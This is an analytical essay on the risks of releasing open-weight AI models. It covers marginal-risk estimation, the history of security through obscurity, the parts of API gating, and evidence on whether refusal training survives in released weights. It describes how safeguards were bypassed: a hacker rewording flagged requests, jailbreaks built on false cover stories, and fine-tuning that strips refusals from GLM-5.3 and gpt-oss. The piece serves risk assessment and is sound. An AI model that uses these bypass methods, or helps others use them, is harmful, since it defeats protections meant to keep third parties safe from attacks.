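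*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this approach. The 25 researchers came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had a stake in open models. They examined seven studies of misuse, on threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

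Developers have since taken up the idea. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its researchers compared them with existing open models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, weigh openness against marginal risk at every stage of a model's life.

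### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from how security engineers analyse threats. One of their test cases was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Attackers could use a model to find flaws faster. They might be lone hackers, small groups or governments, with very different resources.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, since they need only one flaw that works while defenders have to deal with all of them. Skilled attackers also had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks.
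3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run flaw-finding tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with one. A closed model would have been easier to monitor, but its developer would have struggled to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
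5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Here they were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not see the balance shift dramatically as models improved.

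Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but relying on that conclusion now would be unwise. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that open-weight models now help expert users find flaws faster. Defenders are also less certain to have better access to the best tools, as Hugging Face found in July when closed models refused to help it. But a reader who disagrees with the old conclusion can still see which answers have changed and redo those.

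The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone with a copy could then use it with little skill. The images had already clearly harmed victims, and good defences were hard to find.

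### Putting the added risk into numbers

The basic formula is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the yearly expected harm from cyberattacks using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

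In a hypothetical example, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected harm is then $10 million a year. If a new model raises each of these four numbers by 10%, expected harm rises to about $14.6 million, because the increases multiply. The marginal risk is $4.6 million a year, an increase of 46%. An evaluator who measured only the success rate of attacks would put the increase at 10%.

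Murray and colleagues estimated these factors for nine kinds of attack, first with little or no AI and then with the best AI of the time. In seven of the nine, AI raised the expected harm. No single factor explained most of the increase. They asked nine security experts about one kind of attack and used language models to simulate experts for the others. The human experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers and attempts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Their work also measures what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime, not what one more set of published weights adds.

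The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise said in 2024 that the marginal risks and benefits of open models were "extremely difficult" to quantify. It suggested watching for early warning signs instead, such as the abilities of the leading closed models, which open ones tend to match within months or years.

### The choice of baseline

Even with perfect data, analysts can get very different answers depending on their baseline, which is what they assume attackers would have without the release. In this table, which continues the invented example, expected harm with the release is always $14.6 million a year.

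| What attackers could use without the release | Expected harm without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older hacking tools | $6 million | $8.6 million |
| The same, plus existing open-weight models | $10 million | $4.6 million |
| The same, plus closed models they can jailbreak | $14 million | $0.6 million |

The marginal risk is about 14 times as high in the first row as in the last, even though the model and attackers are the same. An opponent of the release could cite $8.6 million and its developer $0.6 million, and both would be honest.

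Studies without a baseline can be even more misleading. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information was already on the internet. Writing for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they called an MIT study "a cautionary tale" because it didn't compare open models with web search or closed models.

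The natural baseline for judging a single release is what attackers would otherwise use, which often includes closed models. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS, who obtained the hacker's files, found little sign of expertise. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got past all ten by rewording the request. An equally capable open-weight model released that month would have added little to what this hacker could do.

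One case can't establish that closed models offer no protection, and both of these have since been overtaken. Using jailbroken closed models as the baseline is also a problem, because their developers can improve the filters later. If they do, harm without the release falls, but the published weights are still in circulation. A release that at first added $0.6 million a year in harm could then add several million a year.

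In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) identify three further assumptions behind the claim that a second dangerous model adds no risk beyond the first. Attackers must know that the first model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three usually hold. The hacker in Addis Ababa, for example, used two models.

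### How small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues raise the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which is that a series of acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total.

A rule could allow any release that raises risk by no more than 5% over the level just before it. If ten developers each published a model that raised risk by exactly 5%, all ten would pass, but the increases would compound to 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The same rule would block a single release that raised risk by 63%. Ten releases might not take long, since Z.ai and Moonshot AI alone released four major open-weight models between June and November 2026.

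The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further, arguing that a developer whose next model would add too much risk can split the advance into smaller steps and take them at the same overall pace. It also rejects the moral reasoning, because a laboratory that runs a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused by another being equally careless. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where no regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

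One possible reply is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, compared its members' practices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). At that time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account, while Microsoft compared its models with the tools already available, including open-weight models. If the limit were 20% above the 2023 level, the first three releases in the example would pass and the fourth would fail, because it would bring the total increase to about 22%.

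Once other developers have used up the allowance, a fixed baseline would forbid further releases even when blocking them might prevent almost no harm. For example, if the total were already 63% above the 2023 level, a company would be barred from publishing a model even if it were no more capable than those already out. The Forum also worries that fixed standards would hold back careful developers while careless ones carried on.

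Another option is a cumulative limit for the whole industry, or a cap on how fast total risk may rise. Someone would then have to track the total and decide who gets the remaining allowance. Separate limits for each company can't replace an industry-wide one, because if ten companies may each add 1% a month, the total still rises by about 10% a month. A regulator with authority over one country's developers couldn't enforce a worldwide limit, which is a serious weakness when most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

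*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes a more modest remedy. It recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and that they prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both comparisons seems sensible. The comparison with existing models is more useful to a developer deciding on one release, while the pre-AI comparison is more useful to a government deciding whether the whole trend is tolerable.

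The 63% figure also applies only if defences do not improve. If defenders cut risk by 5% after each release, total risk after ten releases is about 2% lower than at the start. Accumulation is therefore a stronger objection for threats where defences improve slowly than for those where they keep up.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, or count what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of, which they also acknowledge. A low marginal risk is therefore a good argument for publishing a model, but a high one isn't enough reason to withhold it without an estimate of the benefits.

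### If capable open models are coming anyway

Some security analysts think debates about individual releases are a distraction, because capable models will spread whatever any one developer does. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for anyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Uren thinks they should put more effort into securing computer systems and less into guardrails and export bans.

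Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It identified repairs as the bottleneck. Attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a day on average, while the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of those under active attack has risen from 32 days to 43. Aspen Digital wants the government to provide AI tools, and people who can check the results, to power companies, hospitals and other essential services. It thinks restrictions on American models will become less effective as open ones catch up.

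They make a good case for hardening systems, but delay can still be useful. If an equally capable open model will appear in six months regardless, publishing one today brings the harm forward by six months. This adds much less harm than publishing a model nobody else would have matched for years, but it could still lead to many avoidable break-ins.

Defenders can also use a delay in release to fix flaws. If a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, attackers who get the model after a six-month delay will find about 530 still open. If defenders fix only 1% a month, about 940 remain, and the delay has achieved little. Everyone knew the model was coming in both cases, but the value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work.

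Early figures from Project Glasswing were discouraging. By 22 May 2026, about seven weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Aspen Digital is right that more help with repairs is urgent, but it would also make each month of delay more valuable.

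In the same newsletter, Uren accepts this kind of reasoning about criminals and defends police operations against the networks that spread malicious software, even though one of them, Bumblebee, was back within five months of its disruption in May 2024. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, because the criminals return but first have to spend time and effort rebuilding. Restrictions on models could be worthwhile for the same reason, provided they slow attackers down more than defenders. Giving them up would also mean relying more on society's ability to withstand attacks, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to strengthen that ability as uneven and largely untested.

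## What the history of security through obscurity shows about model weights

Delaying a release only helps if the developer can keep the weights secret in the meantime. Critics of API gates often cite security engineers' more than a century of experience with supposedly safe secrets being exposed. But most of that experience comes from ciphers, and models differ from ciphers in ways that change the lesson.

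### Where the doctrine came from

Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 for armies that had begun to send orders by telegraph. More messages meant more people with codebooks, and a single captured book could expose all their messages. His second rule, that the enemy's capture of the system should do no harm, became famous. His less-discussed third rule was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

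Shannon's version of the second rule, that the enemy knows the system, comes from a 1949 paper. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "open design" was that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are fairly easy to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. They thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access against the user's permissions, which an API can do but a downloaded file can't.

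None of these writers opposed secrecy as such. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the choice of secret matters. Keys make better secrets than designs because people can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from losing one. People can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a random key, but nobody can predict how long a design will stay hidden. A key can't protect everything, though, so a navy that sends a troopship across an ocean has to keep the route secret.

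*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) objects to relying on obscurity because doing so gives defenders false confidence, but concedes that hiding a well-built design can slow attackers down. *Effective Security by Obscurity* (Smith, 2022) goes further and recommends deliberate obscurity as a supplement to other defences. In the best-known failures, designers used secrecy to make up for weak protection.

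### Four secret designs that failed

**DVD copy protection.** When film studios and electronics companies launched the DVD in 1996, they scrambled the films with a secret cipher, the Content Scramble System (CSS). Makers of DVD players received the design and a secret key under licence. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released a program that unscrambled the discs, using a key that one maker of player software had failed to hide properly. The studios could have left that key off future discs, but CSS keys were only 40 bits long, and Frank Stevenson soon found flaws that let a home computer work out a disc's key in seconds without any player's key. Changing the cipher would have left existing players unable to play new discs. For Blu-ray, the industry published the encryption design and relied on keys it could revoke.

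A5/1, a cipher designed in 1987, encrypts the radio link between a GSM phone and the mast. The industry kept the design confidential, but an outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno reconstructed the whole cipher from a phone. Its key was 64 bits long, and many networks fixed ten of those bits at zero. The cipher's internal state was small enough for an attacker to calculate large look-up tables once and reuse them against any call. Karsten Nohl and others released such tables in 2009. A stronger cipher with a public design already existed, but many operators took years to switch.

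The **MIFARE Classic**, a chip card released in 1994, opened office doors and paid fares on transport systems including London's. Its maker, now called NXP, kept the cipher secret for 13 years. In December 2007, Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had reconstructed much of it by photographing the layers of the chip under a microscope. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands then worked out the rest and showed how to copy cards. The key was only 48 bits long, and the card's "random" numbers were predictable. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the researchers from publishing. The court refused in July 2008, reasoning that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from the article. Operators had to replace cards and readers across whole cities.

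Police forces, ports and power companies use TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995. Its encryption designs were available only to companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2023, the Dutch firm Midnight Blue published flaws it had found by extracting the ciphers from a radio. One cipher, TEA1, officially had an 80-bit key, but an undisclosed step shortened it to 32 bits. That cut the number of possible keys from about 10²⁴ to 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer could try in about a minute. The standards body later agreed to publish the ciphers.

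Secrecy lasted from three years to nearly three decades, longer than one might expect from the slogan. But in all four cases the key was too short to protect anyone once outsiders knew the design, and secrecy had kept customers from finding this out. A strong public cipher would have given an attacker nothing to discover. The cases can't show how often secrecy fails, because they exclude hidden designs that nobody has broken or that only a spy agency has broken.

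Every DVD player, phone, travel card and police radio contained the secret design, and anyone could buy one and take it apart. API customers don't receive the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers. These cases are therefore a better argument against relying on safeguards inside a downloadable model than against keeping weights behind an API. CSS, the DVD encryption system, is the closest parallel, because the studios were trying to restrict people who had the player at home. A developer that publishes weights trained to refuse certain requests is likewise trying to restrict people who have their own copy of the model.

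### A flaw that sat in open code

Open-source software can also have serious security flaws. OpenSSL is a free program that many websites use to encrypt connections. In March 2012, its developers released a version with a small error, later called Heartbleed. The program didn't check whether a message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a short message, claim it was long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and private keys. The flaw affected about 17% of secure web servers.

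Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but the error remained for two years until a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. As Hall and colleagues note, the security expert Bruce Schneier had warned that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly.

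A corrected version was available the day the flaw became public in April 2014. Large technology companies began to fund OpenSSL, and two groups of programmers started cleaned-up versions of their own. The announcement also helped attackers. Within days, someone used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, which hadn't yet installed the fix.

Heartbleed took two years to come to light and TETRA's flaws took 28, but two cases can't establish that flaws in open systems are generally found sooner. The difference in recovery is more informative. Websites could install new software and replace their keys within days, while transport operators needed new cards. This was partly because software is easier to replace than hardware, but it also helped that OpenSSL's users had a sound public design to return to.

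### Why openness might cancel out

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, looked for a general answer in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He started from a standard model of how testers find bugs. They find the obvious ones first, and each later one tends to take longer. After a good deal of testing, the chance that the next test of a large program exposes a failure is roughly

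*K* / *t*

where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Better code has a lower *K*.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only attackers face this difficulty, their chance of success per attempt falls to *K* / λ*t*. But if the testers also work without the code, *t* hours of testing remove only as many bugs as *t* / λ hours would with it. The testers leave more bugs behind, but the attackers find them more slowly. These two effects cancel, so the attackers' chance of success per attempt is *K* / *t* again.

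For example, if testers have examined a program for 10,000 hours with the source code, an attacker who also has the code needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. If the code is hidden from both and λ is 5, both work five times more slowly. In 10,000 hours, the testers then find only what they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code, so the easiest remaining flaw would take about 2,000 hours to find with the code. The attacker doesn't have the code and needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

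Openness can still favour attackers or defenders, though some readers took Anderson's result to mean that it never matters. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the paper, compares the result to a theorem that all well-run auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, small differences in the rules meant that some governments earned a great deal from selling mobile phone spectrum and others very little. Anderson's result is useful for finding the cause of such differences in security, because if openness favours one side, at least one of the result's assumptions must have failed. It assumes that there are many bugs, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found.

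Anderson gives many examples of failed assumptions:

- **Slow repair.** IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported them. Another company had nine months to fix a flaw before Anderson's team published it, and spent them arguing about which department was to blame. The threat of publication can make such companies act.
- **Related bugs.** For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with obscure processors that few outsiders looked at. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
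- **Different testers.** Users of open software may report problems more readily, and programmers may write more carefully if they know others will read their code. But volunteers tend to neglect dull parts of a program, which a hostile government might study closely.
- **Too many rare bugs.** If a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, attackers will find one about every 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that same one.

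The last example suggests that removing every jailbreak from a model, whether open or closed, will be hard, because there are far too many possible inputs to test and an attacker needs only one that works.

API gating also breaks the symmetry in favour of secrecy, because the developer can test with full access to the weights while attackers have only the API. If λ is 5 and the developer has tested for 10,000 hours, attackers need about 50,000 hours to find each flaw. Publishing the weights cuts this to 10,000, unless friendly outsiders add 40,000 hours of equally good testing. A popular open model might well attract that much. Anderson also expected an insider's head start to fade in ordinary software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more work than a few dozen employees.

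But testing helps only if someone fixes the flaws. A criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore the corrected version, and could even use the friendly outsiders' 40,000 hours of work as a guide. Anderson's result also covers only resistance to attack, not whether a model endangers third parties when the person running it intends harm.

### When a secret helps the defender

Peter Swire, an American law professor, wanted to explain why soldiers say "loose lips sink ships" while programmers say there is no security through obscurity. An early draft of his answer, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but if they get away or tell a friend, the next one will walk around the pit, and the defender has to dig another elsewhere.

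Swire's full 2004 model, which can be applied to an API filter, has five variables: how well secrecy works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, how well they communicate with each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks.

| | Hidden pit | Software on the attacker's own computer | Undisclosed API filter |
|---|---|---|---|
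| **Does secrecy stop a first attack?** | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| **How many attempts can attackers make?** | Few | As many as they like | Many, until the developer bans them |
| **What do they learn from each?** | Nothing, if they die | A great deal | Usually whether the request got through |
| **Can they tell others?** | Slowly | At once | At once |
| **How fast can the defender change the defence?** | Overnight | As fast as users install updates | As fast as the developer can build and test a change |

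Swire thought that conditions in computing usually favour openness. In 2001 the US military was already counting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and a hidden defence that works only ten times would soon fail at that rate. In the mailing-list post *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he gave the number of attacks and communication among attackers as the main reasons. An API filter also faces many attacks from people who can share what they learn, so a developer should expect attackers to work out its rules. But the developer can limit their attempts and change the filter, which the seller of a DVD player could not do.

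In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) thought the comparison with physical traps was worthless because someone looking for flaws in a program controls their own copy and can restart it as often as they like. He named attacks on web applications, which run on someone else's computer, as one of the few exceptions. API-gated models fit that exception well, but an attacker can test jailbreaks on a private copy of a downloaded model for months without anyone noticing.

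Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed. A company that assumes its filter will puzzle attackers for months may have no replacement ready if they get past it in a week.

Swire made an exception for surveillance, because an intruder may pass a hidden camera without ever finding out, whereas one who falls into a pit learns where it is. API monitoring is more like the camera, so a developer has good reason not to publish exactly what triggers an investigation. It may even have to refrain from acting on what it sees. When the British decoded a German telegram to Mexico in the First World War, they pretended it had leaked from the Mexican government so that the Germans wouldn't realise their code had been broken. Similarly, a developer that bans an account immediately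 may reveal which request gave the user away.

The 2004 article also sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the article, there are four categories. Publication makes most sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, which Swire calls the open-source case. Secrecy makes most sense when disclosure mainly helps attackers, which is the military case. If disclosure does little for either, the information is effectively in the public domain already. If it helps both, it often makes sense to share the information with selected defenders.

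Swire was writing about information, not tools, so his framework has to be extended somewhat to cover weights. But a model that is good at finding software flaws would clearly help both attackers and defenders, and trusted access is an attempt to share it with selected defenders. Swire thought secrecy worked best where defenders could prove who they were and had a chain of command to put fixes in place. Governments and large security companies come close to meeting those conditions, but the thousands of volunteers who maintain free software do not, and they are the defenders a trusted-access programme is most likely to miss.

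### Which parts of an API gate are obscurity

A pharmacy that hides its morphine in an unlocked cupboard behind a poster is relying on obscurity. If it instead secures the cupboard with a well-known make of lock, it is relying on a key, and can change the lock if someone steals the key. The morphine is what the pharmacy is withholding, rather than a design or a key, and changing the lock after the morphine is stolen won't bring it back.

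An API service contains all of these, so calling the whole gate "obscurity" or "access control" is too simple.

| Part of the service | What happens if its secret gets out | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access codes | The developer cancels them and issues new ones | Access control with a replaceable key |
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | Little, since they should work even when users know the rules | Access control |
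| Filters with undisclosed rules | Attackers can plan around them until the developer improves them | Partly obscurity |
| Undisclosed monitoring | Attackers can try to look innocent until the developer changes what it looks for | Hidden surveillance |
| Weights | Whoever has them keeps the model's abilities for good | A withheld capability |

Account checks and revocable access satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle because they don't depend on a hidden procedure. They may still control access poorly, for instance if banned users can easily open new accounts, but this weakness doesn't come from relying on obscurity.

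Filters are harder to classify. A trained filter that judges the meaning of a request should be harder to get past than a secret list of forbidden phrases, but it still has no equivalent of a 128-bit key. An attacker with a copy could test variations of a request in private until one passed, without risking a ban. Hall and colleagues describe a related problem. AI developers optimise their systems, including guardrails, for particular measurements, and people can game a measurement more easily once they know what it is. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research, where publishing a design doesn't normally make it less useful.

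It therefore seems fair to require that a filter still stop most misuse when attackers understand it, with secrecy adding further delay. Requiring it to work just as well after publication seems too strict. The developer can test the filter by giving its full design to outside testers under a confidentiality agreement and asking them to break it. If it then fails to stop most misuse, it was relying mostly on secrecy. The developer should also be able to replace the filter quickly. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic had a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks, which is slower than changing a password but much faster than replacing a city's travel cards.

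Weights fail the third of Kerckhoffs's rules because nobody can usefully change them after a leak. Even if the company trains a new model, the stolen one works as well as before. The doctrine implies that a company shouldn't make everyone's safety depend on a secret it can't replace, though not that the company should have published the weights. Companies need a plan for when the weights get out, through theft or otherwise.

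In this respect, weights are most like the route of CITP's troopship. The navy would rather rely on a key, but it can't, so it guards the route carefully. It only has to do so until the ship arrives. Similarly, keeping a model's weights secret matters less once equally capable open models exist or defenders have fixed the flaws the model could find. A secret that has to last six months is much easier to keep than one that has to last 28 years, as TETRA's did.

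A good reason to withhold weights doesn't justify withholding everything else. Swire argued that companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society, and in Anderson's experience, makers of security products preferred to keep quiet about their bugs. An AI company can keep its weights secret and still publish how well its filters perform, which incidents it has had and how outsiders can report problems. Hall and colleagues note that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the research that would find such problems. Criminals will ignore those terms, so the terms protect the company's reputation more than its users.

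### How published weights differ from published code

Supporters of open weights often point to the success of open-source software, and part of the comparison is sound. As with open code, outsiders can test a model without permission and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. The programs that run open models are ordinary software, so if one of them has a flaw like Heartbleed, outsiders can find it and submit a fix.

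The comparison is weaker when it comes to reading the model. The saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow depends on people being able to recognise a bug when they look at it. A programmer who looked at the right part of OpenSSL could see that a length check was missing. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, with no readable line such as "refuse to help with malware". Researchers can measure what happens inside a model, but they still mostly judge it by its behaviour.

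Flaws in a model are also harder to repair. The correction for Heartbleed was a few lines long, and other programmers could check it before installing it. A person who finds that a model gives dangerous answers can't usually send its developer a few corrected weights. The developer has to train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, and then test it again. People who have built their own versions on the old weights must repeat their work on the new ones. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI, like those in biology, are hard to fix.

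Users' motives may matter even more. Open-source security works largely because the people who can install a fix are also the people who suffer without it. The owner of a website running a faulty copy of OpenSSL, for example, wants the fix because the flaw endangers the site and its customers. That incentive is often missing when people misuse open weights. A gang running a model with broken safeguards endangers other people and sees the broken safeguards as an advantage. The open-source argument still mostly holds for flaws that harm the model's own users, such as a weakness that lets a malicious email take control of a hospital's AI assistant.

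Nobody can recall published code or published weights. Copies of the faulty OpenSSL are still easy to find, but they are of little use to attackers because the flaw only works against people who still run that version. An old copy of a capable model keeps its abilities, and its owner can use them against anyone, so the danger falls only as potential victims improve their defences.

A closer parallel may be the release of personal data. Hall and colleagues recount how companies and public bodies posted supposedly anonymous records online, including Netflix viewing histories and census data. Researchers then showed that they could identify people in them. The discovery improved later practice and led to better mathematical privacy protections, as supporters of openness would hope. But it did not help the people already in the files, because nobody could take back the copies.

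## Whether safeguards survive in released weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so any safeguard in them has to work without the developer's help, against people who are free to change it. Most open-weight models have refusal training, but it doesn't withstand such changes. Researchers have had little success training finished models to resist changes, but more success keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

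### Refusals and the ability behind them

Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. If that text includes virology papers, the model can answer questions about virology. Refusal training, a much shorter later stage, teaches the model to decline some of those questions but leaves the knowledge of virology in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. Someone who knows no virology can remove the wrapper with a little more fine-tuning.

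*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers trained the refusals out of their own open-weight model, gpt-oss. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on a test of difficult science questions.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are now in circulation outside the laboratory. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens refusals by accident too. A hospital that trains a model on its medical notes may end up with one that refuses less, and might not notice.

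### Safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

A model's refusals can be inconsistent even before anyone alters its weights. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the model as Z.ai published it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten long tasks that involved writing exploits with no stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

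These results seem to conflict with SaferAI's test, reported by The Next Web, in which GLM-5.2 refused nothing. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference on hacking. If a model refuses when a user announces a crime but helps when the user only poses a technical problem, its refusal rate depends mostly on how the tester writes the questions, and criminals can word their requests to avoid refusal.

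CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers but ran the American models through their developers' services with the filters on, so some of the American models' lead over GLM-5.2 comes from the filters. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts and did not modify the weights.

Anthropic went further with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple techniques in simulated tests and got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the technique with the 64% success rate needed only a false cover story in the prompt, while the one with 100% involved changing the weights. After that change, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The work cost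 Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and the company estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

According to Vonk, Anthropic could try only the weakest of the three attacks on Claude, since the API rules out the other two. That attack failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The result is useful evidence about the protection the API provides, but weak evidence about how well Claude's refusals would hold if its weights got out, and they might be just as easy to remove.

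Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, despite Z.ai's two-week delay to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress this, as Vonk points out. But CAISI, which has no such interest, also says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the model's safeguards, however robust they are.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

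If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer learns little from measuring how often the released version refuses. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers therefore tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning, and compared the result with models that were already available.

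They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. They also removed its refusals. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

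The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get with jailbreaks. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

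| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biological threats, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
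| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the altered model still couldn't match human experts at debugging protocols. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped, because the original model had never refused the tests and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system,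 but not someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

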